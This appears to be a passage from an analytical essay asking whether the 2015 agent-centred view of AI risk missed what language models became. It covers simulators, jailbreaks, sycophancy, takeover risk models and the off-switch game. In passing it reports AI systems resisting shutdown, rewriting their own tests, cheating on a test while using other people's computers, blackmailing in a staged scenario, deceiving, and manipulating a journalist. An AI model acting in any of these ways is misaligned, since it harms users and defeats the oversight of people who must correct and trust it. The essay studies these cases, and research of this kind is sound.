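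A better objection is that an entity that "perceives and acts" need not have separate parts. The definition fits a language model with a command line as well as it fits a self-driving car. In McKinsey's undated interview *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell defines AI as building machines whose actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and says this includes natural-language systems. On this reading, the agent framing included language models, so it cannot have obscured them.

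The trouble is that a definition this broad gives little guidance. For any system at all, one can write a utility function for the whole history h of its behaviour:

U(h) = 1 if the system did exactly what it was going to do, and 0 otherwise

Every system, including a falling stone, maximises this function, so the function can't be used to predict what a system will do in a new situation. The survey's definition of preferences has a similar weakness. It allows preferences that nobody intended, that the system does not represent internally, and that are brief or limited to one context. This definition fits a language model whose apparent aims change with each prompt, but it gave no reason to expect one. The textbook design, with its separate utility function, does lead to predictions, but language models often violate them.

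### A predictor of people who have goals

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), the best-known argument that language models are not agents, appeared two months before ChatGPT. It compares GPT to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next to a person regardless of what the person wants. GPT likewise has a learned rule for continuing text. The characters in the text may plan and argue, but the rule does not have their goals. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra.

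In the older picture, the thing that engineers train and the thing that pursues a goal are the same. In a pretrained language model they come apart. If g stands for the goal of whoever is writing, an ideal predictor works like this:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(g | text) × P(next word | text, g)

Suppose half of all letters about late rent come from tenants who want a fee waived, and half from landlords who want it paid. The sentence "I have been late only once in six years" appears in 10% of the tenants' letters and 1% of the landlords'. Given that sentence, a language model that had learned these frequencies would put the probability that the writer wants the fee waived at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, and would mostly continue with reasons to waive it. Given a sentence much more common in landlords' letters, it would mostly argue for payment. The agent described in the agenda would update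 its beliefs about the tenant after reading a letter, but its utility function would stay the same.

Janus also explains why such a predictor should not be expected to seize resources to predict better. Pretraining scores the network only on predicting text that already exists, which gives it no incentive to make future text easier to predict. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) illustrates such a seizure with a model that turns the world into a factory for identifying tokens, but does not present this as a forecast.

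A pretrained model is not quite an oracle either, because it aims at realistic text, including people's mistakes.

Critics have disputed this account for different reasons. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 early on, said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus answers that the network does play roles, but that nothing it does requires a separate actor behind them. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a predictor may need more ability than the people it predicts. For example, someone can multiply 89 by 97 and publish the result as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a network has to factor 8,633 to predict what follows the equals sign. Janus largely agrees, and describes a perfect predictor as more formidable than anyone in its training text.

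A more serious limitation is that developers went on to train models with reinforcement learning, which lets a model act and rewards it for the result. Pretraining lacks that incentive. Janus had restricted the claim to networks trained by prediction whose real aims match that training, so the argument applies much less to a 2026 coding agent than to GPT-3. Anthropic still used part of the picture in 2026, when it compared a pretrained model to an author who must understand the beliefs and desires of every character.

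Russell sees a danger in the same mechanism. He told the senators that training on text is a form of imitation learning, in which a system copies another's decisions. Each word a person writes is a decision, often guided by a goal such as winning an election or getting married. A model that imitates the words may therefore learn the goals as "modes", much as it learns French and English, and something in a conversation can switch a mode on. These goals can conflict, so a model could persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

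Russell's example was Sydney, the version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it returned to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. The conversation fits Russell's account, but it does not show that Sydney had a lasting goal, because a network that was merely continuing a melodramatic scene would have written the same words. In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell said of language models, "We don't know if they reason", and he thought it equally uncertain whether they had goals of their own.

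*Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that imitation gives models both a general sense of how to pursue goals and some bad goals, and it connects models' resistance to shutdown with the human wish not to die. The shutdown experiments described earlier only partly support this, because Gemini's written reasoning was about finishing its maths problems, not staying alive.

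The third premise is therefore true of any single, built-in objective. But people with objectives wrote the text that language models learned from, and a system can learn how to pursue an objective without anyone assigning it one.

### The developments one at a time

Blaming the agent framing for a miss requires showing that it directed attention away from the problem. If the same problem arises for agents with separate utility functions, a researcher could have found the problem within that framing.

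| Development | Does it also arise for the 2015 kind of agent? | Part the framing played |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Yes | None |
| Emergent capabilities | Yes | Small |
| General-purpose pretrained models | Only as a component | Moderate |
| Sycophancy | As deliberate manipulation | Large |
| Jailbreaks | Hardly | Large |
| Evaluations | Yes | Moderate |
| Language model agents | In part | Helped to foresee them |

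Scaling laws are the clearest example of a miss that the agent framing does not explain, because they have also been found for agents. In 2021 Andy Jones trained agents of many sizes to play the board game Hex, using a version of the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their strength rose predictably with computing power, and an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of their games. The following year, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found power laws for agents that played Connect Four and Pentago. These agents have an objective, plan ahead and act, much like the ones in the agenda. Someone who thought only about agents in 2015 could have asked how their strength would grow with computing power, but Russell and colleagues did not.

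Agents also develop unexpected abilities. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room, rewarding them only for hiding and seeking. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The agent framing had some influence here, because self-improvement was a ready explanation for sudden progress, but a researcher studying ordinary game-playing agents could have found a simpler explanation.

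The agent framing had more effect on the agenda's failure to foresee general-purpose models. Someone who starts from a complete agent tends to see translation and question answering as parts of it, which is how the agenda lists them. They would have to take a further step to ask whether one part could become able to do what all the others do.

The argument works best for jailbreaks. A passenger might give the agenda's self-driving car a false belief by talking to it, but an attacker would have to break into the computer to change its utility function. It makes sense that the agenda's short-term security section is about malware and software flaws. A language model has no such protected place for its goal. Thinking about agents could lead a researcher to attacks on what a machine sees, as the survey's question about unstable deep learning suggests, but it was much less likely to lead to attacks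 that change whom the machine obeys.

Sycophancy is a similar case. Russell and colleagues had the right principle, but because they were thinking of an agent with aims, they expected deliberate manipulation. RLHF can produce flattery without it. Other ways of thinking about agents could have revealed this, such as Christiano's approval-directed agent, which makes the quality of the overseer's ratings the central problem.

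For evaluations, the modular design of agents encouraged the hope for proofs. But the agent framing is compatible with testing. Car makers test self-driving cars on roads, and both the agenda and the survey recommend secure test-beds. The preference for proofs came at least as much from the success of formal verification in software and the belief that tests on weak systems reveal little about strong ones.

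The behaviour of language model agents supports the agent framing. Russell and colleagues reasoned about a machine that chooses actions to complete a task, and so anticipated agents that gather resources and interfere with their own scoring. If they had written only about the prediction systems of 2015, they would probably have missed their best forecasts and foreseen little else, because those systems were too weak to suggest the later problems.

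The fourth premise is therefore false as stated. The agent framing helps explain some of the misses, particularly jailbreaks and the form sycophancy took, but not scaling laws.

### Other explanations

Researchers who worked on language models, and had no reason to think about agents, missed much the same things. Janus cites the 2016 Google paper "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", which valued better language models because they often improved translation and speech recognition, and noted that larger networks predicted better. The paper did not discuss what a network would have to know to predict all text well. After training small networks to write one character at a time, Janus also failed to consider where steady improvement might lead, and calls this a "huge mistake" that lasted until GPT-3.

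This is stronger evidence against the argument than any passage in the agenda, because the miss occurred without the supposed cause. One could reply that both groups made a related error by treating language as a component. Safety researchers saw it as part of an agent, language researchers saw it as part of a translation system, and neither considered it as a route to general ability. But a researcher can make that error without thinking about agents.

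Russell's testimony suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the scale of language models changed. He described them as a "moderately useful technology that barely registered in the media" until recently, and traced them to the mathematician Andrey Markov in 1913. The older models used only a few preceding words, whereas ChatGPT, he said, in effect uses 3,000. If he is right, the question that mattered in 2015 was what a far larger network could do, and thinking about agents did not prevent anyone from asking it.

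The agenda's failure to foresee general-purpose models is understandable because there was little evidence for them at the time, but that excuse is weaker for its other misses. Researchers had published adversarial examples by January 2015, and they could know that people like agreement without studying language models. A reader of the agenda could have applied its warning about rewards to a customer-service program trained on satisfaction scores.

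The wish for broad support may also have shaped the text. The acknowledgements name 18 people who gave feedback, including economists, a legal scholar, roboticists and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In the conclusion, Russell and colleagues object to the agenda being described as "anti-AI". Because the document was meant for thousands of signatures, they had good reason to avoid betting on one kind of technology. Still, they kept some contentious topics, including superintelligence, and named particular methods such as inverse reinforcement learning. The survey is a better test, because it did not need thousands of signatures and its compilers included many speculative ideas. The compilers also wrote nothing about scaling laws or jailbreaks, so caution about signatures cannot have been the main reason for the omissions.

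The last possible explanation is that the agenda was deliberately abstract. Nobody knew in 2015 how advanced AI would work, so it was reasonable to look for problems that would arise under many designs. This approach worked for shutdown and resources, but it missed problems specific to one design, and jailbreaks depend heavily on the design. An abstract document can fairly be excused for missing such details, but the agenda is not abstract throughout, as its use of the textbook's modules shows.

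The limited evidence and the unexpected effects of scale explain most of what the agenda missed. The agent framing mattered more for problems that Russell and colleagues did notice, because it influenced which systems they expected to have them.

### Wrong, or only early?

People who accept that language models do not fit the 2015 picture disagree about what follows. At one end, a forum post called *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey what they mean and want to a computer, which nobody could do ten years ago. It treats everything written about AI risk before about 2022 as belonging to a different period. The change is real, but conveying an intention to a model does not ensure that the model will act on it. For example, agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment.

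Janus is more moderate, arguing that much of the older work still applies once people adapt it. *Simulators* also quotes a warning from the researcher Alex Flint that the agent framing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people believe powerful machines must be agents with fixed goals, they may build only those and overlook safer designs.

The opposing view, which MIRI's researchers still hold, is that the agent framing was early. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that AI much smarter than people is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to have the wrong goals. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, another forum post, predicts the same outcome while acknowledging that present language models look like evidence against it. One reason to still expect it is that language models get most of their abilities from imitating people,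 and future systems might not.

Others apply the old arguments to current systems. The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI's main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh compares a badly chosen prompt to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched would turn to gold and so could not eat. This updates the vacuum cleaner example, although a language model, unlike the robot, can usually work out what the user meant.

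Developments since 2022 have supported the "early" side. Janus gave three reasons why safety researchers had concentrated on agents: theory suggested that agents were dangerous, reinforcement learning seemed to be the way to general AI, and agents would be useful enough for people to build them. GPT-3 had weakened the last two, but reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training and companies sell agents to millions of people, so both now look much stronger.

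*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, explains that imitation pushed the first language models towards human-like goals. It warns that the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models could push goals away from human ones again, and compares it to the training of AlphaZero, a program known for strange and effective moves.

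The same essay expresses doubt that a language model would behave like the AI in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and says it is hard to imagine GPT-5 doing so. Bostrom's AI makes exactly a million paperclips as instructed, but can never be certain of its count, so it keeps checking until it has used up the solar system. The agents at Hugging Face later did something faintly similar. They already had what they needed to pass their test, but they feared an extra check that did not exist and spent days preparing for it, using other people's computers. Unlike Bostrom's AI, which was confirming honest work, they were trying to hide cheating, and at least one of them gave up a plan when another objected on ethical grounds.

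A weakness of the "early" position is that its supporters can always postpone the date. If they dismiss well-behaved models as too weak and treat badly behaved ones as confirmation, no result could count against their theory. To make it useful, they would have to commit to a prediction in advance, for example that the more developers train models to finish tasks, the less often the models will obey plain instructions to allow shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the source of the earlier comparison with ape-language studies, makes the related complaint that research on scheming models often lacks a strong theoretical framework.

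An AI system may also pose a serious risk without being a maximiser. The AI Frontiers essay points out that humans themselves are dangerous, partly because they compete for scarce resources. It proposes letting capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that they would gain more from cooperation than from force. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) also trace a model's blackmail to human behaviour. Human writing is full of ultimatums, sanctions and unequal treaties, and they see blackmail as an extreme case of a bargain between a strong party and a weak one. A model placed in such a position may reproduce what people often do there, without any alien goal. This accounts for blackmail in a staged office better than it accounts for an agent rewriting its own tests, which reinforcement learning explains more directly.

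*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction, and rejects them all. It appeared in *AI Magazine* ten years after the agenda was published there. Cohen and Hutter's simplest point is that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so they expect the same of a faithful imitator. This is a good answer to the fear that copying human goals is enough to cause catastrophe, but it does not cover models that developers have further trained with rewards.

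Baum's analysis makes it easier to see what depends on the framing. He lists six abilities that might let AI take over, including strategy, hacking and manipulating people, and a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals. In simplified form:

risk = P(the abilities are enough) × P(the goals are dangerous)

In 2024 Baum judged that language models fell well short of the abilities needed to take over. The dispute over maximisers is about a second factor, whether an AI with those abilities would try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-like goals cut the chance that it would try from 50% to 5%, while better models raise the chance that an AI has the abilities from 1% to 20%. The risk is the product of the two, so it doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Someone who was quite wrong in 2015 about the goals AI would have could therefore still be right to worry about it later.

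### Russell in 2026

After OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found it deceptive, Russell said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

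Russell still explains the problem through the standard model. That model worked in laboratories, where a robot might only be able to roll to the lift or display a greeting and its designers could foresee nearly everything it might do. It fails when a powerful machine acts in the real world on an objective that nobody can state completely. Russell wants governments to require certification before an AI model's release, as they do for airliners. He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development.

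Russell's technical alternative still uses an agent, but one that is uncertain about its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others at Berkeley analysed a simple case in 2016. Suppose a machine assigns an 80% chance that its owner would welcome an action and a 20% chance that she would hate it. The action would be worth 10 to her in the first case and −20 in the second.

- Act without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
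- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the owner decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the owner knows what she wants, the machine does best by leaving her the off switch, because she will use it only when the machine's action is bad for her. This solves the shutdown problem in the agenda's example without anyone having to assign a utility to being switched off.

The calculation assumes a machine that holds explicit probabilities about what its owner wants and acts on them. Developers can train a language model to ask before it does something drastic, and it may learn to do so reliably, but they cannot inspect the network to check that it is uncertain about the right things.
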